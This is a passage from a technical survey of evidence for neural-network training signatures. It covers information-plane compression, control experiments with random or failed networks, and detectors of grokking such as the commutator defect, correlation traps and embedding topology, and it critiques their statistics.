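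The wider literature is just as divided. Lorenzen and colleagues sorted 21 studies using a table from Geiger's *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020). Six had found a compression phase, six had not, and nine had mixed results. More recently, *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to estimators' sensitivity to their settings, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes compression as depending on both the activation function and the estimator.

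The largest recent test is a preprint by Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. They trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1, which makes mutual information finite without added bins or noise. Estimates from too few samples can still be too low. For example, twenty independent fair binary units have an entropy of 20 bits, but an estimate from 1,000 samples can't exceed $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, because the samples contain at most 1,000 distinct patterns. By their calculation, the 10,000 test images in common datasets are enough for a layer of about ten such units, but many earlier studies used wider layers.

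In most of their experiments, the average over the last 50 epochs was at least 25% below the highest value. They call this late-stage compression, but their measure also counts falls that happen early. In one of their clearest examples, the fall happened within the first 100 of 3,000 epochs. In all the examples they plot, the value was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that binary units start with varied random patterns, whereas small starting weights put the outputs of ordinary units into a few bins near zero. The tanh unit above shows the same effect, with 2.64 bits at a weight of 0.1 and 4.88 at a weight of 1. The rise at the start of the original curves may therefore also have depended on the bins.

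The evidence that compression improves generalization is weak. Nothnagel and Geiger found that the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the amount of weight decay. Chelombiev and colleagues found that only compression in the output layer correlated with accuracy. Neither result rules out a benefit in particular networks, but a fall in $I(X;T)$ is not a reliable general sign that a network will generalize.

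Some researchers now use measures that explicitly depend on the measuring tool. In the preprint *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output. Their score is the fraction of the variation in those patches that the decoder recovers. They applied it only to nine image networks that had finished training, so their results don't show whether a compression phase occurs during training. Larger decoders recovered more from layers that narrow their input, so the scores for those layers are only lower bounds on how much of the input can be recovered. The comparison between trained and random weights depended less on decoder size. In 18 of 20 cases, whichever set of weights scored higher with the simplest decoder also scored higher with the largest.

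## Evidence from controls: runs and networks without the mechanism

Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained weights with random ones. Random weights can serve as a negative control, which is a run or network that lacks the mechanism and on which a valid detector should not fire. If the detector does fire on the control, something other than the mechanism can trigger it. If it doesn't, the control rules out only explanations that apply equally to the control and the test run. Any other difference between the two could still explain why the detector fired on the test run.

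### What a mismatched control leaves open

Write the detector's output as $f(M, s)$ again, where $M$ is 1 if the mechanism operates and $s$ is the setting. Suppose the test run has the mechanism in setting $s$, and the control lacks it in a different setting $s'$. The difference between their outputs has two parts:

$$f(1,s) - f(0,s') = \big[f(1,s) - f(0,s)\big] + \big[f(0,s) - f(0,s')\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the mechanism and the second is the effect of the setting. A researcher who trains only these two kinds of network can measure the sum of the two effects but can't tell how much comes from each.

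Grokking studies often use runs without weight decay as controls, as in Xu's test of the $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ detector. These runs often fail to grok, but their weights and gradients also differ from those of runs with weight decay, so a detector could separate the two groups by responding to weight decay alone. For example, a detector that triggers when effective rank falls below 70% of its initial value would probably separate them perfectly, even though weight decay alone triggers it in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers.

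### Controls that keep the regularization

Researchers can prevent grokking, or wait for it to fail, without changing the weight decay:

| Control | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | Network, optimizer, weight decay | Fewer examples to memorize, and fewer updates in each pass through the data |
| Shuffled labels | Inputs, number of examples, optimizer, weight decay | The network has no rule to learn and must memorize every answer, which usually takes longer |
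| Seeds that fail to grok | The whole setting | A failed network may still contain part of the mechanism |

The shuffled-label control showed that Mehendale and Chopra's periodicity detector gives false positives. The other two controls are easy to build from the runs that Ootani (2026) describes in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, a single-author preprint. Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters, pretrained on a small amount of ordinary text, on modular arithmetic with a modulus of 10 or less. The network is small enough to train hundreds of times. Ootani counts a run as grokking if held-out accuracy ever reaches 70%, although the delay is short, with training accuracy leading held-out accuracy by a few tenths at most during the transition.

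On the task $(a \cdot b + c \cdot d) \bmod 10$, none of 5 runs with different seeds grokked when trained on 10% of the 10,000 possible inputs, and all 5 did with 40%. The weight decay was the same, but the larger training set also gave the network four times as many updates per pass. Testing a detector on these runs would therefore require comparing them after equal numbers of updates. With 20% of the inputs, 4 of 10 runs grokked, so a researcher could compare them with the other 6 without this adjustment.

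Ootani used failed seeds in this way to test several candidate signatures, training 42 networks on modular addition at a fixed setting for each of two moduli. With a modulus of 10, 5 networks grokked, and the effective rank of the embedding had a correlation of −0.55 with held-out accuracy, as expected for a compression signature. With a modulus of 7, 39 grokked and the correlation was about −0.05. Periodic patterns in the embedding, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a larger transformer, did not predict accuracy for either modulus. Periodic patterns in the outputs did, but Ootani points out that a network that answers a periodic problem correctly will almost necessarily have periodic outputs. These correlations are imprecise because only 5 networks grokked with a modulus of 10 and only 3 failed to grok with a modulus of 7.

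Rounding errors provide even more closely matched pairs. Changing the number of processor threads changes the order in which a computer adds the terms of a long sum, and therefore the last digits of the result. Ootani trained 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, keeping the starting weights, the data and the order of the examples the same. The outcome changed for 49 of them. Seed 57 reached 80% held-out accuracy with one thread and 0% with four, while seed 132 went from 25% to 100%. Each of these pairs contains one network that grokked and one that did not, and the two differ only because of rounding.

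Applying a detector to both members of each pair would be a much stricter test than comparing runs with and without weight decay. The pairs need some selection, though, because a single test answer can move a network across the 70% line. These runs trained on 80 of the 100 possible inputs, so only 20 are left for testing and each answer changes test accuracy by 5 percentage points. Pairs like seed 57's would be the most informative.

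### Saliency maps from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a natural control for methods meant to show what a network has learned. The best-known early use of this control involved saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) compared maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks after randomizing their weights. They randomized all the layers at once, one after another until all were random, or one at a time with the rest left intact. If a map stays the same after randomization, it can't depend on what the network learned. A gradient-based explanation of the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, by contrast, is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do. In a second test, they compared maps from a normally trained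 network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods passed both tests in full. It adds that numerical similarity scores sometimes showed differences between maps that looked much the same to the eye, so the results depended partly on how the maps were compared.

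The test result also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a method that only traces outlines will highlight much the same pixels as a method that finds what the network used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore describes a modified test with several objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one: its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

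### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct a network's activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to a single concept. To check this automatically, they have a language model describe the text that activates a latent, then use the description to tell words correctly marked as activating it from words marked incorrectly. The better the model does, the more interpretable the latent is considered to be.

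In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of them. One version had the weights from before training. Two had random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, but one of these kept the trained embeddings. The fourth kept all its trained weights but received a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a stable representation.

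The scores cover 100 latents per SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the version with random inputs scored close to chance. A high score therefore requires consistent inputs but not trained weights.

The way Heap and colleagues randomized the weights also affected their results. On several measures, randomized networks that kept the trained weights' mean and variance were closer to the trained network than its own starting weights were. They suspect this is because the size of the weights changes so much during training. If they had used only the starting weights as a control, they might have attributed a difference in weight size to learned features.

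The SAE latents from random networks may describe real structure in the text that doesn't come from training. Any particular concept appears rarely in text, so the input is already sparse, and a random network may pass much of that structure on. Heap and colleagues illustrated this by mixing three sparse signals into two dimensions and sending them through a small random MLP. The outputs were still sparse after they reversed the mixing. Sparse input could also explain why other researchers found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones, since useful chess concepts need not be rare. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the scores also separated trained from random weights better in the smallest Pythia models than in larger ones, which process the same kind of text.

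One measure, the entropy of a latent's activation across different words, did separate trained from random weights. In later layers, latents in random networks still responded to only one or a few words, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range. However, entropy was also high in the version with random inputs, so high entropy does not rule out random inputs, just as a high interpretability score does not rule out random weights. Requiring both high entropy and a high interpretability score would exclude both controls, but this rule would need testing on networks that were not used to devise it.

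### Dead salmon and null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that this problem affects most methods for explaining neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the photographs, because it involved so many tests that some passed by chance.

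Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, by giving it random weights and running it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, at $p < 0.05$. At that cut-off, 100 independent tests on pure noise yield five false findings on average. The standard Bonferroni correction would require $p < 0.0005$ for each of the 100 tests, and the researchers expect a correction of this kind would eliminate their correlations.

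They also trained a probe that predicted sentiment from the random network's activations better than chance. A correction for multiple tests doesn't address the main problem here, since even a random network passes on information about which words a sentence contains. The probe shows that sentiment is readable from the activations, but it provides no evidence that the network learned to compute it. To support that claim, the trained network has to beat random networks as well as chance. If a researcher applies the same method to $N$ random networks and $k$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, a standard test gives

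$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+N},$$

so it takes at least 19 random networks to reach $p = 0.05$.

Méloux and colleagues call this a low bar. They recommend other null models that test narrower questions, such as randomizing one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, or using a partly trained network. For a grokking detector, a partly trained network is usually better, since an untrained one differs from a grokked one in everything that training changes. But even if a detector passes every such test, its results may fit several incompatible explanations equally well, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem.

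### Networks that grok and then fail

The main control in a series of preprints by Prakash and Martin is a network that has memorized its training data but doesn't yet generalize. They kept training long after grokking. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), they trained a three-layer ReLU MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this late failure anti-grokking.

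In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) also studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Its average test accuracy fell from 97% in the grokking phase to 68% afterwards. They write in the abstract that accuracy in both this network and the digit network fell "back to chance", but chance is 10% for digits and about 0.9% for addition.

They looked for signs of this failure with WeightWatcher, an open-source tool for analysing weight matrices. For an $N \times M$ weight matrix $W$ with $N \ge M$, it computes the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ and fits a power law, $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, to the density of the largest ones. According to the theory behind the tool, $\alpha$ is above 5 or 6 in nearly random layers, close to 2 in ideal ones and below 2 in overfitted ones. The 2025 preprint claimed that $\alpha$ alone distinguishes all three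 phases.

| Measurement | Before grokking | Grokking | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mean $\alpha$ | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition, mean $\alpha$ | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Digits, traps in first and second layers | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 7.5 and 1 |
| Digits with weight decay of 0.01, traps in first and second layers | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Addition, mean traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

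The claim held for the digits but not for addition, where $\alpha$ returned almost to its value from before grokking. The rule that a value below 2 indicates overfitting was wrong in both phases. Four of the transformer's eight matrices were below 2 when it generalized well, while the lowest value after the collapse was 3.17. (According to the paper's text, some layers do fall below 2 after the collapse, which contradicts the table.) Prakash and Martin suggest that other irregularities in the matrices distort the fit, and they now treat $\alpha$ as a secondary signal.

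Their main signal is the correlation trap. To find traps, WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of a matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and recomputes the eigenvalues. If the entries behaved like ordinary random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, nearly all the eigenvalues would lie below

$$\lambda_+ = \sigma^2\Big(1+\sqrt{M/N}\Big)^2.$$

A trap is an eigenvalue clearly above this edge. Shuffling preserves only the values of the weights, so correlation traps, despite their name, don't measure correlations between weights. They come from the values themselves, such as a few very large weights. One large weight can be enough, because an entry of size $a$ makes the largest eigenvalue at least $a^2/N$. After the collapse, the first layer of the digit network, with $N = 784$ and $M = 200$, contained a weight of −14.78, so its largest eigenvalue after shuffling must be at least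 0.28. The edge would be 0.06 if the other weights had kept their initial standard deviation of 0.165.

Trap counts have been more reliable than $\alpha$. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), they also rose as test accuracy fell in an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. Other proposed measures did not distinguish the collapse from grokking in the digit network. Activation sparsity, the share of units with activations below a threshold, rose before grokking and was still rising during the collapse, so an increase could precede grokking or accompany collapse. Absolute weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse, although an earlier study had proposed a sharp fall as a sign of generalization.

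The controls are weaker than they look, because the networks without traps had trained for much less time. For the digits, the table compares step 100,000 with step ten million, and any quantity that builds up during training would differ between them. Prakash and Martin used a rescaled version of the digit network to reject the simpler explanation that traps only reflect the size of the weights. But the average weight norm in that experiment was 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during it and 27.6 after the collapse, so the norm also rose when the network failed. Growth in a few weights over a long run could cause traps, but uniform growth couldn't, because multiplying every weight by the same number scales the eigenvalues and the edge by the same factor.

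A better control would train for just as long and keep its accuracy. The digit network with a weight decay of 0.01 comes closest. Its test accuracy dipped slightly after the peak and then held nearly steady for a long time, yet the network ended with traps in both layers. Prakash and Martin emphasize that it had fewer traps than the network without weight decay, which fits the idea that more traps mean a worse decline. But an alarm that responded to any trap would have treated a minor decline as a collapse. Prakash and Martin also say the pattern held across random seeds, but they don't give the number of seeds or the results for each.

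Experiments that removed traps haven't shown that traps cause the failure. When Prakash and Martin replaced one trap in the digit network with a random direction, the network's bias towards the digit 5 shrank. But in most cases, removing a trap either lowered accuracy further or had very little effect. Prakash and Martin also report traps in two large open-weight language models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Those trap counts can't establish overfitting without a comparable model known not to be overfitted, and Prakash and Martin describe them as screening evidence only.

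A collapsed network may still contain some of the original mechanism. In the addition transformer, the embedding's strongest periodic components were at the same three frequencies before and after the collapse, but their share of the total power fell from 89% to 12%. If a detector for circular arithmetic flagged the collapsed network, that wouldn't clearly be a false positive.

### When to believe a null result

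A null result can mean that there was nothing to find or that the measurement couldn't register it. A positive control is a change known to have an effect, and it shows whether the measurement responds. Ootani used one for the experiment on thread counts, where 74 of 300 seeds grokked with one thread and 81 with four. An early comparison had suggested that changing the number of threads cut the rate from 95% to 55%, so the near-equality needed an explanation. Ootani varied the weight decay, which other researchers had already found to affect grokking:

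| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 20% | 27% | 90% | 0% |

The grokking rate clearly can change. The preprint gives ten seeds for each value, but ten seeds can't produce a rate of 27%. That figure probably comes from the thread experiment, since 81 of 300 is exactly 27%. The high rate at 0.1 also held in a separate experiment, where 86 of 100 seeds grokked. The runs at 1.0 would make poor negative controls for a detector because they apparently failed to learn the task at all. Their average best accuracy was 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

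This positive control shows that the measurement can register a change of about 60 percentage points, but doesn't show whether it can register a change of 5. Sensitivity to small effects depends on the number of runs. Of the 49 seeds whose outcome changed, 21 grokked only with one thread and 28 only with four. If thread count had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.9 to +2.2 percentage points, so the null result is good evidence against a shift in the overall rate outside that range. Ootani puts the uncertainty in a single rate at 15 to 30 points either way with ten seeds, so the same null result from ten seeds would have meant little. The null result applies only to the overall rate, since thread count changed the outcome for about one seed in six.

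Xu's detector needs a positive control under ReLU, where it raised no alarm in 15 runs. Its alarms under the square activation show that the code works, but not that the detector could register a second direction of movement in a ReLU network. To test this, a researcher could take the recorded weight changes from a ReLU run, add artificial movement along a second direction, and increase it until the detector raises an alarm. If that took far more movement than repulsion could plausibly produce, the 15 runs without an alarm would be no evidence that the signature was absent.

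## Evidence from repeating a detector on other tasks and architectures

A detector that passes its controls in one setting may still fail in another. The direct test is to repeat it, unchanged, on a different task or architecture. This usually changes many parts of the setting at once, so a failure is hard to trace to any one of them. A success supports the signature in a wider range of settings, provided that the detector could have failed.

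Xu tested the commutator defect first on modular arithmetic and then on two sequence tasks, and calls it a robust and architecture-agnostic warning of grokking. The evidence comes from single-author preprints on small transformers.

### What the commutator defect measures

Training data reach a network in batches, which are small random samples of the examples, and each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Take two batches, $A$ and $B$. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, take a gradient step on $A$ and then one on $B$, and call the result $\theta_{AB}$. Then go back to $\theta$ and take the steps in the opposite order to get $\theta_{BA}$. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

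$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B\rVert}.$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients at $\theta$, and $\eta = 0.001$ is a fixed step size that doesn't depend on the learning rate. The steps are only trials, and training continues from $\theta$. Xu takes the median over several pairs of batches and raises an alarm when $D$ first exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of the first three measurements.

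The order of the steps matters only if a step on one batch changes the gradient on the other, which happens where the loss is curved. Xu therefore interprets $D$ as a measure of curvature. For small steps,

$$D \approx \frac{\lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert},$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives, which describe the curvature. Each term on top contains one gradient, but the bottom contains two. If both gradients shrink by a factor of ten and the curvature stays the same, $D$ grows by a factor of ten.

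A network with a single weight $x$ shows how large this effect can be. Let the losses on the two batches be $\tfrac12 a x^2$ and $\tfrac12 b(x-1)^2$, whose curvatures are the constants $a$ and $b$. Both constants cancel in the defect, which is exactly $1/(|x|\,|x-1|)$. The defect rises 45-fold, from 0.011 at $x=10$ to 0.5 at $x=2$, as the weight approaches the two minima, although the curvature never changes.

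In a real network, curvature also tends to shrink as the fit to the training data improves, so the two changes may partly cancel. Xu mentions rescaling the calculation when gradients become too small for the computer's number format. Plotting the gradients and the curvature separately would show which drives the rise. If the gradients do, the alarm may mainly indicate that the network has fitted its training data, which by definition happens before grokking.

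### Three tasks and their alarms

The first preprint covered transformers trained on six operations modulo 97, four of which grokked. In the follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu added two tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. In the Dyck task, it takes a string of 24 parentheses and outputs how many are still open at each position. The three transformers differ in which parts of the sequence each position can attend to. In an encoder, each position can attend to the whole input. In a causal decoder, it can attend only to earlier positions. An encoder–decoder combines the two.

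| | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Encoder | Encoder–decoder | Causal decoder |
| Parameters | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Training examples | 4,704 | 2,048 | 50 |
| Runs that grokked | 12 of 18, at the main learning rate | 12 of 13 | 15 of 16 |
| Of these, alarm before grokking | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Reported exponent for lead time | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.13 |

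Xu reports the SCAN result as 11 of 11, but this leaves out a run that grokked at step 2,500 without an alarm, so the detector missed 1 of 12. For Dyck, the preprint gives the number of alarms as 15 in one place and 14 in another; its list of runs contains 15.

These detection rates are high, but an alarm that comes before grokking is only weak evidence that the two are linked. For modular arithmetic, Xu supports the link with a sign test, which assumes that an alarm unrelated to grokking would be equally likely to come before or after it. But an alarm that went off whenever training accuracy reached 100% would also come before grokking in every run.

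False alarms are the bigger problem. In the two arithmetic operations that did not grok, the defect rose to 30–50 times its early value, well above the threshold's tenfold requirement. These may not be clean controls, since Xu says only that none exceeded 78% test accuracy, so they may have partly generalized. When Xu removed weight decay, the operations that otherwise grok did not generalize, but their defect still showed a comparable acceleration. The total rise in the defect did separate the operations, with at least 513-fold growth in those that grokked and at most 47-fold in those that didn't, but only in hindsight, because the curves overlapped early in training. Xu concludes that the alarm is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The missed SCAN run is a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary, at least with this threshold.

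The follow-up claims zero false positives in six control runs without weight decay. That figure is the number of controls that grokked, but a false positive is a control in which the alarm went off. The two seeds that failed to grok, one on each new task, would have been better controls because they had the same weight decay as the successful runs.

### How a clock produces a power law

Xu's main quantitative claim is that lead time follows a power law. If $T$ is the grokking step, then

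$$\text{lead time} = C\,T^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ above 1 on all three tasks. The warning period would then take up a growing share of training as training gets slower, and Xu reports that it reaches 95–97% at the lowest learning rates.

But lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so $T$ appears on both sides. Suppose the alarm always goes off at step $c$, whatever the network is doing. The lead time is $T-c$, and the slope of its logarithm against the logarithm of $T$ is

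$$\frac{d\ln(T-c)}{d\ln T} = \frac{T}{T-c},$$

which is above 1 for every positive $c$. With $c = 1{,}000$ and grokking at steps 1,700 and 115,000, the earliest and latest in the SCAN fit, the slope between the two points is 1.21.

Xu lists the alarm and grokking steps for every SCAN run, so the fit can be repeated. With the actual alarms, the 11 runs give the reported exponent of 1.18 and an $R^2$ of 0.990. Replacing every alarm with step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a fixed alarm produces nearly the same law. The fixed alarm would also have come before grokking in all 12 runs, including the one that the detector missed.

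The timing of the real alarms varied somewhat, from step 700 to step 3,000, and was latest at the lowest learning rate. But it poorly predicted when a network would grok. Alarms at step 1,000 preceded grokking at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. Among the three runs with a learning rate of 0.0005, the alarm step varied by a factor of 1.5 and the grokking step by a factor of nine.

On Dyck, the alarm steps varied more, from 200 to 13,500, but the exponent depends on one run. The reported exponent of 1.13 uses all 15 runs. Excluding the run whose alarm came only 200 steps before grokking lowers it to 0.97, so the warning period no longer grows faster than training time.

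The modular arithmetic exponent comes from more data, with six learning rates that differ by up to a factor of 300. From the main learning rate to the lowest, the average grokking step rose about fiftyfold, from 2,700 to 136,000, while the alarm step rose about fivefold, from roughly 1,600 to 8,000. Again, an exponent above 1 means only that a lower learning rate delays the alarm by a smaller factor than it delays grokking. The fit uses only 43 runs. If all three seeds of the four operations grokked at every rate, there were 72 grokking runs, and the alarm was missing or unusable in the other 29. Many of those 29 probably had high learning rates, where Xu notes that memorization and generalization overlap.

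### Two definitions of the grokking step

Lead times also depend on when a network counts as having grokked. For modular arithmetic, Xu uses the first step with 90% test accuracy. For SCAN and Dyck, the main analysis requires at least 98% in three consecutive evaluations, so the exponents in the table above don't measure quite the same thing. A later analysis in the follow-up uses the first step with 95% for six of the same runs:

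| Run | Alarm | First step at 95% | Sustained 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

Under the looser definition, the average lead time falls from 4,733 steps to 800 on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN. The stricter definition is useful because accuracy can be unstable. At the highest learning rate on Dyck, accuracy crossed 98% more than 80 times in each run, and one network first reached 98% at step 900 but did not stay there until step 11,900. But much of the longer lead time is the interval between when a network first generalizes well and when it does so reliably, which has nothing to do with the detector.

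### Boosting and suppressing the defect

If the defect reflects a cause of grokking, changing it should change when networks grok. Xu tested this on modular arithmetic by pushing the weights every 50 steps along the direction in which the two orders of training disagreed. The pushes were 50 to 500 times as large as a normal gradient step. All 27 runs still grokked at around step 3,200, no earlier than without the pushes.

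To suppress the defect, Xu first found the 16 directions along which the attention weights had moved most in an earlier run. The experiment then split each gradient $g$ into the part within those directions, $g_\parallel$, and the rest, $g_\perp$, and replaced it with

$$g_\parallel + (1-s)\,g_\perp.$$

Grokking came 20–25% later with $s = 0.75$, and none of the 12 networks grokked with $s = 1$. With 16 random directions for comparison, intermediate values of $s$ changed the grokking step by less than 50 steps. Xu concludes that the learned directions are special.

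The random directions are an unfair comparison. Sixteen random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so the formula multiplies the whole gradient by $1-s$. AdamW divides by gradient size, which cancels this uniform scaling. The random version should therefore do almost nothing, whether or not the learned directions matter. A fairer control would use random directions that contain the same share of the gradient. At full strength both versions prevented grokking, because a network whose weights can move in only 16 directions can hardly learn. Suppression also removes most of the gradient along with the defect, so it can't show that grokking requires the defect itself.

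Results on the other tasks were different:

| Intervention | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| None | Grokked at 9,500–17,500 | Grokked at 2,900 |
| One large push | Did not grok | 1,500 |
| Repeated noise | 8,500 | About 40% earlier |
| Removing the gradient outside the learned directions | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Penalizing that part of the gradient | Did not grok | Delayed |

On SCAN, the network with noise grokked at step 8,500, about 11% sooner than the fastest untreated seed at 9,500. Xu reports a 32% speed-up over that seed, but 32% would fit a baseline of about 12,500, perhaps the middle seed. In the main experiment, three untreated networks at the same learning rate grokked at steps 6,500 to 7,200, all earlier than the network with noise. On Dyck, the baseline of 2,900 steps comes from a single seed, and the other two seeds at that learning rate took 4,400 and 7,500 steps. The delay to 4,500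 is therefore within the normal range. The speed-up to 1,500 is outside it, but needs repeating with more seeds.

Xu interprets these differences as a spectrum in which modular arithmetic responds least to boosting and Dyck responds most. The interventions also differed, since the arithmetic networks received repeated pushes and the Dyck network received only one. Suppression may not work the same way even within arithmetic. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) trained transformers on two or three arithmetic tasks at once and found that removing less than 10% of the gradient outside the learned directions prevented grokking. More extreme removal let the two-task networks partially recover.

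### How far the claim of universality reaches

The three tasks differ in their inputs, outputs and amounts of data, which is more variety than most grokking detectors have been tested on. But every network is a transformer, and every SCAN and Dyck network that grokked used AdamW with a weight decay of 1.0 and gradient clipping. Neither preprint includes an MLP or a run with SGD. "Architecture-agnostic" is too strong a claim, given what happened to Xu's other detector under ReLU.

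Xu tested modular arithmetic with a weaker weight decay of 0.1, a lower learning rate, an extra layer and a changed optimizer constant. The alarm preceded grokking in both runs. The preprint gives the lead time as about 558,000 of 570,000 steps (98%), but the next row of the table lists the same quantity as 0.55. The multi-task preprint, which covers up to 90 runs, reports that lead time varies systematically with weight decay, so an exponent measured at one weight decay may not hold at another.

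### Trajectory concentration changes its order

Xu tracked a second signature on the same tasks, the share of the weights' variation during training that lies along a single direction. Principal component analysis of the weights saved during training finds the direction with the most variation. In modular arithmetic, this direction accounted for 68–83% of the total. A random walk in a space with very many dimensions would put about 61% ($6/\pi^2$) of its variation along one direction, so the raw percentages are less impressive than they look. Xu compared them with simulated random walks and found them 5 to 20 standard deviations higher.

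The candidate warning is the turning point at which movement that had been concentrating starts to spread out. It preceded grokking in modular arithmetic and Dyck, but in SCAN, concentration kept increasing during and after grokking. Xu therefore rejects the turning point as a universal precursor. This negative result is useful because the turning point failed in SCAN runs where the commutator alarm did precede grokking.

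The Dyck result is less secure than it looks because its lead time depends on how grokking is defined. Xu gives the turning point for one seed, at step 600, and places grokking at step 2,900, a lead of 2,300 steps. In the table of definitions above, the same seed first reached 95% accuracy at step 600, so the lead is zero by that definition. SCAN would remain an exception under both definitions.

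### Loops in the embedding

Some detectors have a narrower scope because they look for a structure that only certain tasks produce. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) looks for loops in the embedding of modular addition networks. Its method, persistent homology, treats the embedding of each number as a point and connects every pair of points closer than a distance $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ grows, the connections may form a loop and later fill it in. The loop's persistence is the difference between the values of $\epsilon$ at which it forms and is filled in. Points spaced evenly around a circle form one loop with high persistence, while scattered points form many loops with low persistence.

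The experiments used two-layer transformers and three-layer MLPs, with three moduli and five seeds each. With a modulus of 197, the highest persistence rose during grokking from about 0.08 to 0.20–0.25 in the transformer's embedding and to 0.29–0.35 in the MLP. The result therefore extends across architectures, although both used GELU, AdamW and the same weight decay. Total persistence, the sum over all loops, was less consistent. In the MLP's third hidden layer, it rose slightly with a modulus of 197 but fell with 113 and 149.

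Tang and colleagues also shuffled a fraction of the training labels. Transformers with up to 10% of the labels shuffled still grokked and developed the signature. With 20% or more shuffled, they did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the signature disappeared. This control keeps the weight decay, so it is good evidence that the loop is linked to generalization on this task. On handwritten digits, where the answers have no circular order, the results were diffuse, as expected of a detector of circular structure.

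The detector could also miss a network that adds on circles. Suppose an embedding for addition modulo 97 uses all 48 available frequencies with equal strength. The squared distance between the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{48}\Big(2-2\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-b)}{97}\Big) = 97$$

for every pair of different numbers. All the points are equally far apart, so all the connections appear at once and no loop forms. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, which needs 45 frequencies to reach 99% of its periodic pattern, comes close to this case. Tang and colleagues' MLPs evidently did not, so "works in MLPs" depends on which solution the MLP learns.

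### An alarm tested for false positives

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) makes much narrower claims and tests them more strictly. Its detector uses only the network's outputs. At regular points in training, it records the log-probability the network assigns to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples, and summarizes these values by 19 quantiles. It then fits a linear rule for how the quantiles change over a window of training. The residual is the relative error of that fit, which is large when the outputs change in a way the rule can't reproduce. The detector raises an alarm when the residual stays above ten times that run's baseline for two windows in a row.

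They evaluated the alarm on transformers with new seeds, 5 of which grokked and 12 of which did not:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
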